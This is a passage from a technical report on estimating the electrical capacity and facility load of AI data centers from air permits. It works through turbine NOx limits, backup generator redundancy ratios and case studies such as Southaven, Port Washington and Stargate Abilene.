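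Later filings may replace the machine list or add to it. Virginia DEQ lists four permits for a Visa data center in Loudoun County, dated from 2007 to 2011, all with the same registration number. DEQ's list does not show whether each permit covers the whole site or only new generators, but the permits themselves normally do. If a new permit supersedes the old one, as Amazon's 2024 permit in Northern Virginia did, the analyst needs only the new machine list. If it covers only an expansion, the analyst has to combine the two lists, using the unit numbers to avoid counting a generator twice.

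A search by address can also return machines from an unrelated project. MDEQ's *MZX Tech LLC*, the Mississippi regulator's online record for the Southaven site, includes permits dating back to 2000 that earlier owners held for a power plant there. One of the old construction permits has no end date. MZX Tech's turbine application (0680-00119) belongs in an estimate for xAI, but the earlier owners' permits (0680-00097) do not.

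A current permit may leave out machines that are running. In a comment on the Southaven draft permit, the NAACP (2026), a civil rights organization, objected that it covered the 41 proposed turbines but not the 27 temporary ones already at the site. The permanent turbines then fell behind schedule, and xAI kept relying on temporary units. The permitted capacity and the capacity at the site therefore came from largely different machines, and adding them would have counted both the temporary turbines and their intended replacements.

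The state order on the site's turbines is more useful for following a project's phases because it gives each unit's arrival and planned retirement dates, along with its type, rating and controls. Few permit files are this detailed. For most sites, an analyst can make a similar table from successive permits, installation notices and satellite images, with one row per machine and a note of whether there is evidence that the machine exists.

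### Recovering a turbine plant's capacity from its NOx limits

When a turbine permit gives emission limits but no ratings, the analyst can work out the capacity from the limits. The analyst first finds how much NOx the turbines may emit per unit of fuel, then divides the hourly NOx limit by that figure to get the fuel use per hour. Dividing the fuel use by the heat rate gives the electrical capacity. Southaven is a good test of this method because its approximate capacity is public.

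Regulators usually express the performance of a turbine's controls as a concentration of NOx in dry exhaust, corrected to 15 percent oxygen. EPA Method 19, a federal procedure for calculating emission rates, converts this into pounds per million Btu. Burning natural gas with 1 million Btu of heat produces about 8,710 cubic feet of dry exhaust if there is no excess air. Turbines take in far more air than the fuel needs, so Method 19 scales up the volume using the oxygen content of normal air, 20.9 percent. One part per million of NOx weighs 0.0000001194 pounds per cubic foot. At 2 parts per million, a common limit for a gas turbine with SCR, the result is:

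2 × 0.0000001194 × 8,710 × 20.9 ÷ (20.9 − 15) = 0.00737 pounds of NOx per million Btu

Dividing each turbine's hourly limit by 0.00737 gives its fuel use. For Southaven, this requires matching the permit's three blocks to the three turbine models. Only assigning the limits in the order of the application gives the total that Gauld and colleagues report for all 41 turbines, 103.4 pounds (46.9 kg) an hour.

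For the last step, the table uses an assumed heat rate of 10,000 to 11,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which means the turbine turns 31 to 34 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. This range is typical for gas turbines without a steam cycle and does not come from the Southaven file. The manufacturer's data for each model would narrow it.

| Turbine model | Number | NOx limit, each (lb/hour) | Fuel use, each (million Btu/hour) | Output, each (MW) | Total output (MW) |
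|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar PGM-130 | 17 | 1.45 | 197 | 18–20 | 304–335 |
| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | 3.05 | 414 | 38–41 | 602–662 |
| ProEnergy 6000PE | 8 | 3.74 | 508 | 46–51 | 369–406 |
| All turbines | 41 | | | | 1,275–1,403 |

The plant's total fuel use comes to about 14,030 million Btu an hour, and its capacity to roughly 1.3 to 1.4 GW. This capacity estimate is 6 to 17 percent above the reported 1.2 GW, which is a good result for a method that uses no ratings.

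The most likely reason for the gap is that an hourly limit has to cover the worst hour of the year. Turbines burn the most fuel in cold weather, when they can produce the most power, and a company may request some extra margin. The reported 1.2 GW is a continuous figure, so it should be lower than the peak.

The annual limits support this explanation. They total 401 tons for the 41 turbines, or an average of 91.6 pounds an hour over the year. With that average, the same calculation gives 1,130 to 1,240 MW, a range that includes the reported capacity. The close match may be partly luck. Emissions during startup and shutdown raise the estimate, because SCR works poorly until the exhaust is hot, while any downtime the company assumed for maintenance lowers it.

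The assumed concentration affects the estimate more than any of this. If the hourly limits reflect 2.5 parts per million instead of 2, the estimated capacity falls to between 1,020 and 1,120 MW. The permit or the regulator's technical review often states the concentration, so it is worth checking both before doing the calculation.

Heat rates can introduce a smaller error. Turbine makers usually quote them using the fuel's lower heating value, which leaves out the heat carried away by water vapor in the exhaust. Method 19 uses the higher heating value, which is about 11 percent greater for natural gas. An analyst who uses a heat rate from a maker's brochure without converting it will overestimate capacity by about 11 percent. If the application gives the turbines' heat input directly, the analyst needs only the converted heat rate to calculate capacity, and can use the NOx limits to check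 the result.

### Why the method is weaker for backup generators

A turbine's hourly emission limit depends mainly on its size and the quality of its emission controls, but the annual limit for a backup fleet often reflects only the permit threshold. Amazon could have requested the same 99 tons for twice as many generators by accepting about half the operating hours for each.

The Missouri application shows how far wrong an estimate can go. Its 476 large generators account for 93 tons of the annual NOx limit. With SCR, they emit 0.72 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and without it 8.7 grams. Someone who had only the 93 tons, and had to guess the rest, could arrive at any of these capacities:

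| Assumed hours per year | Assumed exhaust controls | Estimated capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | SCR | 1,309 |
| 100 | SCR | 1,165 |
| 500 | SCR | 233 |
| 89 | None | 109 |
| 500 | None | 19 |

Only the first row is right, and it depends on an hours figure that Ramboll calculated from the full list of generators. A file that includes that figure will often include the list too. The application gives two limits on hours, and choosing the wrong one, the 500 hours in the third row, makes the site look less than a fifth of its real size.

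The type of exhaust control can be just as hard to guess. Ehrlich used Oregon permits to build a database of every generator at 14 Amazon data centers, and found that four sites had both controlled and uncontrolled units. In Virginia, the application date is a clue, because DEQ now presumes that diesel generators at data centers will have SCR or something equivalent, but only for applications received on or after July 1, 2026. A permit issued after that date may still be based on an older application with a much higher emission rate.

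Estimating capacity from carbon dioxide does not require knowing how much pollution the SCR removes, because SCR has almost no effect on carbon dioxide. Amazon's application estimates that the whole site would emit 92,949 tons of carbon dioxide a year, using a factor of 163.05 pounds per million Btu of diesel. That is about 1.14 trillion Btu of fuel, and at 9,735 Btu per kilowatt-hour the generators would produce about 117,000 megawatt-hours. Dividing by 88.98 hours gives 1,316 MW, the same total as the machine list. Dividing by 500 hours gives only 234 MW, so this method still requires the correct operating hours.

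An analyst can avoid the problem by looking for an hourly limit on each generator, because an estimate based on that limit does not depend on how many hours a year the generators may run. For the 3516E, dividing 4.39 pounds an hour by a control target of 0.5 grams per horsepower-hour gives an engine of about 3,980 horsepower, within 2 percent of the true figure. The analyst then has to convert engine power to electrical output and multiply by the number of generators, which a site plan or satellite image may show.

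## Converting backup generator capacity into facility load

Operators install spare generators, so published ratios put a data center's facility load at 50 to 80 percent of its backup capacity. At some of the largest AI sites, though, the generators cover only a small part of the load, so any of these ratios would give an estimate many times too low.

### Redundancy schemes

Engineers write N for the number of generators that can just carry the full load, and name most redundancy schemes by what they add to N. Suppose a building has a facility load of 36 MW and uses 3 MW generators, so that N is 12:

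| Scheme | Generators | Capacity (MW) | Load as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (no spares) | 12 | 36 | 100% |
| N+1 for the whole building | 13 | 39 | 92% |
| N+1 in each of three halls | 15 | 45 | 80% |
| Four groups, any three of which can carry the load | 16 | 48 | 75% |
| 2N | 24 | 72 | 50% |
| 2(N+1) | 26 | 78 | 46% |

With N+1, one spare can replace any generator that fails. But if each hall has its own electrical system, a spare in one hall can't back up another, so the building needs three spares, one per hall. The four-group scheme protects against losing a group of four generators at once. A 2N design duplicates the fleet, and 2(N+1) also gives each fleet a spare.

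Mission Critical describes a 2N system at a Vantage Data Centers building in Santa Clara, California, with six 3 MW generators. Their combined capacity is 18 MW, but the building's load can't exceed 9 MW if half the generators must be able to carry it. Vantage could afford full duplication partly because an efficient design had reduced the load.

Permit files don't always specify the redundancy scheme. Main (2026), in *data centers' diesel generators are a top concern for Virginians*, cites state guidance that data centers in Virginia have two to three levels of redundancy in their generators. If that meant two or three complete fleets, the load would be a third to a half of capacity. It could also mean spares within each hall plus a few shared ones, which would put the load much closer to capacity.

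### The published ratios

Business Insider estimates a data center's maximum load at 50 to 80 percent of its generator capacity, and its average use at half of that maximum. It developed the method with industry and academic experts. The 50 percent figure matches the 2N building in the table, and the 80 percent figure matches the building with a spare generator in each hall.

An earlier investigation of Amazon by Insider, now Business Insider, used a single ratio to convert generator capacity into load. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, told the reporters that data centers generally use at least 60 percent of what their generators can produce. The permits covered 102 operating or planned Amazon data centers in northern Virginia, with more than 4.6 GW of generators. Applying Ren's ratio, the reporters estimated a load of at least 2.7 GW.

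Two industry executives gave Insider higher ratios. Weston Swenson, who runs the data center company Novva, said his sites have about twice as much backup power as server load, and that cooling brings the total load to almost 70 percent of generator capacity. Estimating facility load at 50 percent of his generator capacity would therefore leave out cooling. Sean Brady of the property firm Cushman & Wakefield said operators often match generators to the site's full power capacity, then use no more than about 80 percent of that capacity.

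A planned campus in Delaware provides a check on these figures because its developer disclosed both the generators and the load. Starwood Digital Ventures' *Application for a Coastal Zone Act Status Decision* (2025) lists 504 generators of 3 MW and 12 of 1.5 MW, for a total of 1,530 MW. The developer expects the 11 buildings to use 1.2 GW, or 78 percent of the generator capacity.

| Basis | Load as a share of generator capacity | Load implied by Amazon's 4.6 GW |
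|---|---|---|
| Business Insider's range | 50–80% | 2.3–3.7 GW |
| Ren | At least 60% | At least 2.7 GW |
| Swenson | Almost 70% | About 3.2 GW |
| Delaware campus | 78% | About 3.6 GW |
| Brady | About 80% | About 3.7 GW |

Greenpeace assumed that one generator in three was spare, which puts the load at 67 percent of generator capacity, near the middle of the 50 to 80 percent range. For Amazon's planned site in Missouri, with 1,316 MW of generators, that range gives a load of about 660 to 1,050 MW. The load would be close to the upper end if Amazon builds to the same margin as the Delaware developer.

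Epoch AI doesn't apply a fixed discount to backup capacity. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly far below it.

### Business Insider's national estimate and its critics

Business Insider estimated that data centers permitted by the end of 2024 would use 149.6 to 239.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year if all of them came online. With the 2025 permits, the estimate rose to between 224.3 and 358.8 TWh.

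Analysts can convert these figures to power, which they need to estimate the number of chips. Dividing the later estimate by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average load of 26 to 41 GW. Doubling that to reverse the earlier halving gives a maximum load of 51 to 82 GW. Both ends of the range imply about 102 GW of generators, up from 68 GW a year earlier. If the whole increase came from the 176 data centers first permitted in 2025, they would average about 194 MW of generators each, compared with 55 MW for the older sites.

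The method produces a range because only the operator knows which backup scheme it chose. The 36 MW building in the first table, for example, could have 39 MW of generators or 78 MW. Amazon called the method misleading because of this range, but a single figure would be falsely precise. Amazon's objection is stronger against the midpoint, which Business Insider uses in its graphics, because there is no evidence that real sites cluster there.

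QTS, a large data center developer, objected that it currently uses less electricity than Business Insider estimated. QTS is right about the timing, because the estimates project future use and the totals assume that every permitted site comes online. For the QTS campus near Eagle Mountain, Utah, the estimate of 1.9 to 3 TWh a year implies about 860 MW of generators and a maximum load of 430 to 690 MW, but these figures don't show how much power the campus uses today.

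PJM (2025), which runs the power grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, assumes that a new data center takes at least 36 months to reach full demand. It also assumes that the site will use only 70 percent of its final capacity unless there is evidence for a different figure. Brady told Insider that companies often build more space than they need at first and fill it over about ten years.

Business Insider's assumption that average use is half the maximum load is harder to defend for a mature site. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025) reports a load factor of about 90 percent for data centers served by Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, where Blackwell directs the data center business. This load factor is average use divided by the peak that customers actually reach. If that peak is 70 percent of what the site could draw, as PJM assumes, average use would be 63 percent of the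 maximum load. Business Insider's method would then understate a mature site's annual use by about a fifth.

National totals also suggest that the average is too low for operating sites. Better Data Center Project's *Diesel Generators at Data Centers* estimates that US data centers had 55 GW of diesel generators in 2024 and used about 200 TWh of electricity. That use averages 23 GW, or 42 percent of generator capacity, just above the 25 to 40 percent range in Business Insider's method. The comparison is weak evidence if the group derived its generator total from electricity use, because the two totals would then not be independent.

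### Virginia's generators and its measured load

Virginia is a good place to test the ratios because its utilities meter data centers separately. The Better Data Center Project counts 27 GW of permitted generators there at the end of 2025, slightly more than the 26 GW obtained by multiplying the Sierra Club's generator count by its average rating. If maximum load is 50 to 80 percent of generator capacity, 27 GW of generators would support 13.5 to 21.6 GW.

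The measured load was much lower. PJM (2026) reports that data centers in its Dominion zone, which covers most of Virginia, drew 5,563 MW at the July 2025 peak, or 21 percent of the permitted generator capacity. An estimate of the state's current load based on the ratios would have been 2.4 to 3.9 times the measured load.

Most of the gap probably comes from sites that are unfinished or only partly full. Blackwell (2026) puts Dominion's data center peak in 2025 at 4 GW, or 41 percent of the 9.8 GW contracted by data centers already connected. NOVEC, an electric cooperative in northern Virginia, reports that new data centers start with little or no load and add to it over several years. Some of its customers also wanted more power in 2025 than the transmission lines in eastern Loudoun County could deliver.

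Comparing the 2025 load with older permits partly corrects for the delay between permitting and use. The 2025 load was 51 percent of the 11 GW of permitted capacity that the Piedmont Environmental Council found in 2023, at the bottom of Business Insider's range. Some of the load came from data centers with later permits or in other parts of the state, so the ratio for the older sites alone must be lower.

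The ratios agree better with the power that data centers have reserved. In July 2025, Dominion had another 7.1 GW of contracts for sites under construction. Its total of 16.9 GW is within the 13.5 to 21.6 GW range. The match is rough because NOVEC's customers would add to the total and the contracts don't cover exactly the same sites as the permits. Still, a generator count is a better guide to what a site may eventually draw than to what it draws now.

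The same applies to Amazon's 2.7 GW. Dominion's data center customers together drew 2.8 GW in 2022, so Amazon can't have been using 2.7 GW then unless much of its power came from elsewhere. In 2025, Dominion's seven largest or fastest-growing customers together accounted for 72 percent of its data center demand, or about 3 GW. Amazon therefore probably wasn't using 2.7 GW that year either, although NOVEC may supply some of its load.

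Virginia Conservation Network's *Data Center Siting & Transparency* reports more than 13,000 permitted backup generators in the state, up from about 10,500 at the end of 2025. At the same average size of 2.5 MW, they would total more than 32 GW.

Oregon's 6 GW of backup generator capacity includes proposed generators as well as permitted ones, according to Latitude Media. Ratios of 0.5 to 0.8 would put the eventual load at 3 to 4.8 GW if companies build everything. Adding up the public files would also miss Google's generators in The Dalles, because the state agreed to keep that list secret. When Ehrlich modeled a regional blackout at Amazon's 14 Oregon sites, outside experts separately estimated how much power the data centers needed and how much each generator would supply, rather than assuming that every generator would run at its full rating.

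### Port Washington: 87 MW of generators for a gigawatt campus

Vantage is constructing Lighthouse, a four-building campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin. According to Levens (2026) in *Critics fume over diesel generator health concerns at AI data center*, OpenAI and Oracle will use it. The state regulator, Wisconsin DNR, lists 45 diesel emergency generators with a combined output of 87 MW on its project page, *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*.

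At 50 to 80 percent of their capacity, these generators would suggest a load of 44 to 70 MW. But Vantage Data Centers' *Port Washington (Lighthouse)* gives the campus 902 MW of critical IT load, more than ten times the generator capacity. In a lawsuit against the regulator, the Sierra Club puts the facility load at more than 1.3 GW, according to Ziehm, in *Lawsuit filed over data center pollution permit*. The two figures are consistent, since dividing 1.3 GW by 902 MW gives a peak PUE of 1.44, close to Epoch AI's default of 1.4. The ratio method would therefore underestimate the facility load by a factor of 19 to 30.

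Even if the permit covers only the first of four equal buildings, the generators' 87 MW would be only 39 percent of that building's IT load of about 225 MW. Vantage appears to have chosen to install fewer generators. In the City of Port Washington's announcement, *Port Washington Plan Commission Approves Vantage Data Center Design* (2025), officials said that reducing their number would limit noise during an outage.

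The file is in the Wisconsin DNR's air permit records under facility number 246185280. The agency's *Public Notice Of An Air Pollution Control Permit Application Review* (2026) lists the site as "Vantage WI-1," with construction permit 25-MIN-094 and operation permit 24618528A-F01. Vantage applied in August 2025, and the state issued the permit on June 12, 2026.

The draft permit's fuel limit also points to a small fleet. Clean Wisconsin (2026), an environmental group that commented on the draft, reports a limit of 324,000 gallons of diesel a year for all the generators combined. The generators are of three models, including the Caterpillar 3516E that Amazon plans to use in Missouri. At the 3516E's rate of fuel use, 87 MW of generators could run at full output for about 53 hours a year. A fleet large enough for 1.3 GW would burn the same fuel in three and a half hours, barely enough time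 for routine testing.

The campus's 87 MW of generators clearly can't carry its full load, even though Vantage advertises N+1 redundancy (one spare unit) across the campus's systems. A redundancy label describes the spares for the equipment the generators protect, and that equipment can be a small part of the site.

Another AI site in Wisconsin, Microsoft's in Mount Pleasant, appears to have full backup. A Clean Wisconsin table lists 186 diesel generators and a first phase of 450 MW for the site. If the generators are rated at 2.5 to 3 MW each, their total capacity is 465 to 558 MW, enough for the whole first phase. The table doesn't give their ratings or show whether some of them are for later phases.

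Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that reliable grid power allows the company to do without onsite generation for the AI chips at its Fairwater site near Atlanta. It also omits the batteries that normally supply power until generators start. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates the site's IT power at 636 MW, equivalent to about 769,000 H100s. Any generators there would serve other equipment, so an estimate based on them would miss most of the site's load.

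When a site with little backup has its own power plant, the analyst can estimate the load from the turbine permit instead. Port Washington and Fairwater Atlanta rely mainly on the grid, so they have no turbine permits to use.

### Why a training cluster can need less backup

Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, and the software regularly saves its progress in files called checkpoints. If the power fails, the operator loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart, but people outside the company may not notice. A data center that hosts a bank's payment system can't just stop and restart later, because customers need it at that moment.

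A rough calculation shows why Microsoft might accept the risk at Fairwater Atlanta. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the site's 636 MW of IT power corresponds to about 760 MW of facility load. Generators for all of it would cost $760 million before any spares, at Latitude Media's figure of roughly $1,000 per kilowatt, or $38 million a year over 20 years. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capital cost, $24.1 billion, comes to about $550,000 per hour of operation when spread over five years. The generators would therefore need to prevent about 70 hours of downtime a year to pay for themselves.

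Microsoft expects the grid supply to be available 99.99 percent of the time, which leaves 53 minutes of outages a year. Even if those minutes were split among several short outages, each followed by hours of restarting, the lost time would probably stay below 70 hours. The calculation leaves out interest, maintenance and any income lost during an outage. Microsoft also reports that skipping the traditional backup equipment brings its sites into service sooner.

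The operator will still want backup power to protect stored data and the network, and cooling pumps may have to keep running while the chips shut down. These needs could explain a fleet like Port Washington's 45 generators, although public descriptions of the project don't say what the generators will power.

A site's use can also change. Microsoft designed Fairwater for several kinds of AI work, and a cluster that trains models this year could answer users' requests next year. Users notice an outage immediately unless the company can send their requests to another site. Knowing that a data center is for AI therefore doesn't establish how much backup it has.

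### When to trust the ratio

The 50 to 80 percent range is reliable only for sites that draw their main supply from the grid and have enough generators to carry the whole load. To check the second condition, the analyst needs a rough estimate of the facility load from another source, such as a utility contract, a statement by the developer or the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which is accurate enough to detect a shortfall like Port Washington's.

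If no such figure exists, generator capacity per square foot of building can serve as a first check. The Delaware campus would have about 250 watts per square foot, roughly the same as Vantage's older 2N building in Santa Clara, while Port Washington would have 35. Three sites are too few to set a firm cutoff, but a figure far below 250 at a new AI site is a reason to suspect partial backup.

The analyst can then compare the permit's total with the independent estimate of the load:

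- If the generators total 1.25 to 2 times the estimated load, use the 50 to 80 percent range.
- If they total between 1 and 1.25 times the load, the site probably has full backup with few spares, and its load is 80 to 100 percent of generator capacity.
- If they total less than the load, discard the ratio and use the independent estimate.

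## Converting onsite turbine capacity into facility load

Turbine capacity can exceed a data center's load because developers buy spare turbines, allow for the power that turbines lose in hot weather, and build ahead of planned growth. It can also be far below the load if the site has a grid connection, since the turbines may supply only part of the power or run only when the grid fails. An analyst therefore needs to know how a site uses the grid before estimating its load from a turbine list.

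### Grid supply and surplus capacity

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, give three examples of how to supply a 1,000 MW data center:

| Main supply | Onsite generation (MW) | Most it can draw from the grid (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 250 | 1,000 |
| Onsite plant, with a full grid connection | 1,200 | 1,000 |
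| Onsite plant, with a small grid connection | 1,200 | 250 |

For the same load, the air permit would list 250 MW of generation in one case and 1,200 MW in the others. The limit on grid power is more likely to appear in a utility contract or a grid operator's filings than in the permit.

Some plants also have more capacity than the data center needs because the owner plans to sell power to the grid. Oil and Gas Watch describes a proposed plant in Midland County, Texas, with 3,428 small gas engines totaling 1,543 MW. It would first supply a nearby customer, possibly a data center, until that customer gets a grid connection. Afterward it would provide the customer's backup power and sell electricity to the grid when demand is high, so the 1,543 MW can't be treated as one customer's load.

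A permit may cover only the start of a project, as at Vantage's site near San Antonio. At OpenAI's data center in Shackelford County, Texas, VoltaGrid got approval for 210 gas generators totaling 700 MW, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to power new Texas data center off the grid*. Of these, 197 are for primary power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 1,400 MW of IT power at the site, twice the capacity in that permit. Holbrook and colleagues now count more than 500 larger engines there, totaling more than 2.1 GW.

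### A worked example with spare turbines and hot weather

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) sizes a power supply by starting with the most power the servers can draw. It multiplies this by a PUE that the site exceeds in only 1 percent of hours, then adds 5 percent to allow for component failures. By this method, a data center with 100,000 H100 chips needs a supply of about 131 MW.

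Suppose this data center has no grid connection and uses GE LM2500 turbines with a nameplate capacity of 34.1 MW each. A gas turbine typically loses 0.5 to 1 percent of its output for each degree Celsius above its rating temperature of 59°F (15°C). At 95°F (35°C), a 15 percent loss is a reasonable assumption, which leaves 29 MW per turbine. The data center then needs five turbines, although four would be enough at nameplate capacity.

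The plant also needs spare turbines. Suppose each turbine is out of service 5 percent of the time for repairs or maintenance, and that these outages are independent. With five turbines, at least one would be out 23 percent of the time, and the plant would fall short whenever that happened in hot weather. With seven, it would fall short only if three or more were out at once, which would happen 0.4 percent of the time. A data center ten times the size would need 46 turbines in hot weather, and seven spares would make it about as reliable.

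| | 131 MW load | 1,310 MW load |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines needed at nameplate capacity | 4 | 39 |
| Turbines needed at 95°F | 5 | 46 |
| Turbines including spares | 7 | 53 |
| Total nameplate capacity (MW) | 239 | 1,807 |
| Load as a share of nameplate capacity | 55% | 72% |

The larger plant needs proportionally fewer spares because the share of its turbines out of service varies less from day to day. If diesel generators or the grid can cover for failed turbines, the developer can leave out the spares. The load would then be 77 percent of nameplate capacity at the smaller site and 84 percent at the larger one.

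An analyst starting from a permit can reverse the calculation:

facility load = (turbines listed − spares) × nameplate capacity of each × share of output left in hot weather

For the larger plant, this gives 46 × 34.1 × 0.85, or 1,333 MW. That is 2 percent too high, because the developer had to round up to a whole number of turbines. If the number of spares is unknown, 55 to 85 percent of nameplate capacity is a reasonable range for the load of a site that runs entirely on its own turbines. Batteries, even large ones, should be left out of the total because they only store power. Holbrook and colleagues report that the gas company Liberty Energy told investors its data center clients' batteries average half the power capacity of their gas generators.

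Three planned sites with their own power plants provide a rough check. The table converts IT power into facility load using Epoch AI's default peak PUEs of 1.2 and 1.4.

| Site | Onsite generation (MW) | IT power (MW) | Facility load (MW) | Load as a share of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas | 2,125 (gas engines) | 1,400 | 1,680–1,960 | 79–92% |
| OpenAI's Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2,450 (fuel cells) | 1,300 | 1,560–1,820 | 64–74% |
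| Microsoft, Abilene, Texas | 1,398 (turbines) | 672 | 806–941 | 58–67% |

Shackelford has the highest ratio, probably because gas engines lose less power than turbines in hot weather and a fleet of 500 small machines needs few spares relative to its size. The other two sites are within the 55 to 85 percent range.

### The machines at Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene, which the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI and Oracle, is an example of a site that has turbines but gets most of its power from the grid. It has state approval for 10 turbines and 62 backup diesel generators. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center to Abilene Data Center Campus* (Meszaros, 2025), a filing by Crusoe's environmental consultant, lists them all. They are easy to count because the regulator had asked the company to put each machine on its own line instead of writing entries like "GEN-1 thru GEN-3."

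| Machine | Number | Rating, each (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar C175 diesel generator | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Caterpillar 3516 diesel generator | 28 | 2–3 | 73.5 |
| Baudouin diesel generator | 28 | 2.8 | 78.4 |
| **All diesel generators** | **62** | | **169.9** |
| Solar Titan 350 turbine | 5 | 38 | 190 |
| GE LM2500 turbine | 5 | 34.1 | 170.5 |
| **All turbines** | **10** | | **360.5** |

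The filing doesn't give the turbines' ratings. The GE figure comes from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, and the total turbine capacity comes from Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station*. Subtracting the GE turbines' capacity from the total leaves 38 MW for each Titan 350. The NOx limits at Southaven implied 38 to 41 MW for the same model.

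Crusoe has also applied to install 41 more turbines and 18 more diesel generators. Global Energy Monitor lists the new turbines at 1,398 MW, or 34.1 MW each. It lists the new diesels at 190.9 MW, which seems too high because each would have to produce 10.6 MW. That figure may be the total for all 80 diesel generators, since subtracting the existing diesels' 169.9 MW leaves 21 MW, or about 1.2 MW for each new one. The machine list in the application would show whether this is right.

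The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's summary of the expansion application gives emissions, including a proposed NOx total of 760 tons a year, but no megawatts. The Southaven calculation, with the same assumption of 2 parts per million, gives about 2.1 to 2.4 GW of turbines, which is at least 50 percent too high. The total covers all the proposed equipment, probably including the diesels, and the turbines' actual limit may be looser than 2 parts per million.

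### Backup or main supply?

Crusoe told Floodlight that it will use the 10 turbines only for backup power, although the state allows them to run continuously. The permit can't show how Crusoe will use them, but other evidence mostly supports the company's claim.

Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that the company has said the campus draws mainly on the Texas grid. The first 200 MW phase started up in September 2025, four months before Crusoe finished building the turbines. Some turbines may have been running by then, but the data center didn't need the whole plant to start.

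The campus's owner has also asked to burn diesel in each of the five GE turbines for up to 200 hours a year, which would let them run when the gas supply fails. The site's equipment list includes a 40,000-barrel diesel tank. At a typical heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, a full tank could run all five turbines at full output for between five and six days.

Some evidence points to use beyond backup. Floodlight's thermal image from late March 2026 shows one turbine running, though it could have been a test. Cleanview suggests that the turbines may have powered training runs at first and would become backup as the grid connection grew. Global Energy Monitor doesn't classify them as backup. Crusoe could also switch to continuous use without a new permit, because the current one already allows it.

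### How wrong the turbine list would be

Epoch AI has six estimates of the power each building at Stargate Abilene can draw, based on direct reports of power capacity, the cooling equipment, or the number of chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

The Abilene campus has eight buildings, so its facility load would be about 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that Crusoe planned. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the IT power at 824 MW, which implies a peak PUE of 1.43.

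| Method | Estimated load (MW) | Error against 1,176 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 turbines, full capacity | 361 | 3.3 times too low |
| 10 turbines, at 55–85% | 198–306 | 3.8 to 5.9 times too low |
| 10 turbines and 62 diesels, full capacity | 530 | 2.2 times too low |
| 51 turbines, including the 41 proposed | 1,759 | 50% too high |

If we used Epoch AI's lowest or highest estimate instead of 147 MW, the combined capacity of the 10 turbines would still be too small by a factor of 3.1 to 4.2. Discounting that capacity for spares and hot weather makes the estimate worse, because the turbines aren't the main power supply.

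Even together, the turbines and diesels could carry only 45 percent of the load. As at Port Washington, comparing onsite capacity with floor area would have given some indication that capacity understated the load. Floodlight puts the buildings at roughly 4 million square feet, so the site has about 130 watts of onsite generation per square foot, around half the level at the two fully backed-up sites.

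A developer's announced capacity may be IT power rather than facility load. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe completed the first two buildings in 12 months. Crusoe announced 200 MW for them, or 100 MW each. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 103 MW for IT power and well below its 147 MW for facility load, so the announced capacity was probably IT power.

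### The 41 turbines for a different customer

The proposed turbines are for a separate data center. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, Crusoe first planned the expansion for OpenAI and Oracle, but Microsoft acquired the site. The site will have two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each, which Epoch AI expects to open in September and November 2027.

Both sets of turbines have the same site name, coordinates and registration number in the Texas permit records, but the applicants are different. Crusoe Energy Systems LLC wants to build the new turbines, while the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association owns the existing ones. A difference like this is a reason to check whether the turbines serve the same customer.

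Crusoe plans 900 MW of onsite power for Microsoft, which would bring the combined campuses to about 2.1 GW, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads*. The 900 MW is 64 percent of the new turbines' nameplate capacity. Assuming the worked example's hot-weather loss, 32 turbines could supply 900 MW, leaving nine spares. Six spares would match the example's reliability, so Crusoe may be allowing for growth or for more frequent outages.

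The 51 turbines total 1,759 MW, about 15 percent below the combined load of the two campuses. The totals are this close only because two larger errors partly cancel: the turbine list understates OpenAI's load by about 815 MW and overstates Microsoft's by about 500 MW. An estimate of either company's computing power from these totals would be badly wrong.

Turbine orders can be misleading in the same way. By June 2025, Crusoe had ordered 29 GE turbines totaling nearly 1 GW but had not announced where they would go. Cleanview noticed that these and the Titan turbines together came to about 1.2 GW, the planned size of Stargate Abilene, and suggested that most or all could be for that site. Only five of the GE turbines are on the existing campus's list, so the match in capacity was weak evidence of where the rest would go.

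### National totals of planned onsite power

In 2026, Cleanview counted 73 GW of planned power plants for data centers across the country, BloombergNEF counted 126 GW, and Global Energy Monitor counted 189 GW. These totals measure different things, and all are far above the capacity now running.

Cleanview counts data centers that plan to generate their own power. Its first count, in *Bypassing the Grid*, used permits and equipment deals instead of press releases and found 46 data centers with a combined capacity of 56 GW. Floodlight reports that by June 2026 Cleanview had found nearly 60 data centers planning their own gas plants. Five states hold 83 percent of the proposed capacity in Cleanview's updated count.

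BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counts the generating capacity of 99 proposed gas plants in 22 states. Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, warn that some are long shots or phantom projects and not all will be built. If every plant ran at 60 percent of capacity, the low end of the range they used, the plants would generate about 660 TWh a year, more than three times the electricity that the Better Data Center Project estimates all US data centers used in 2024.

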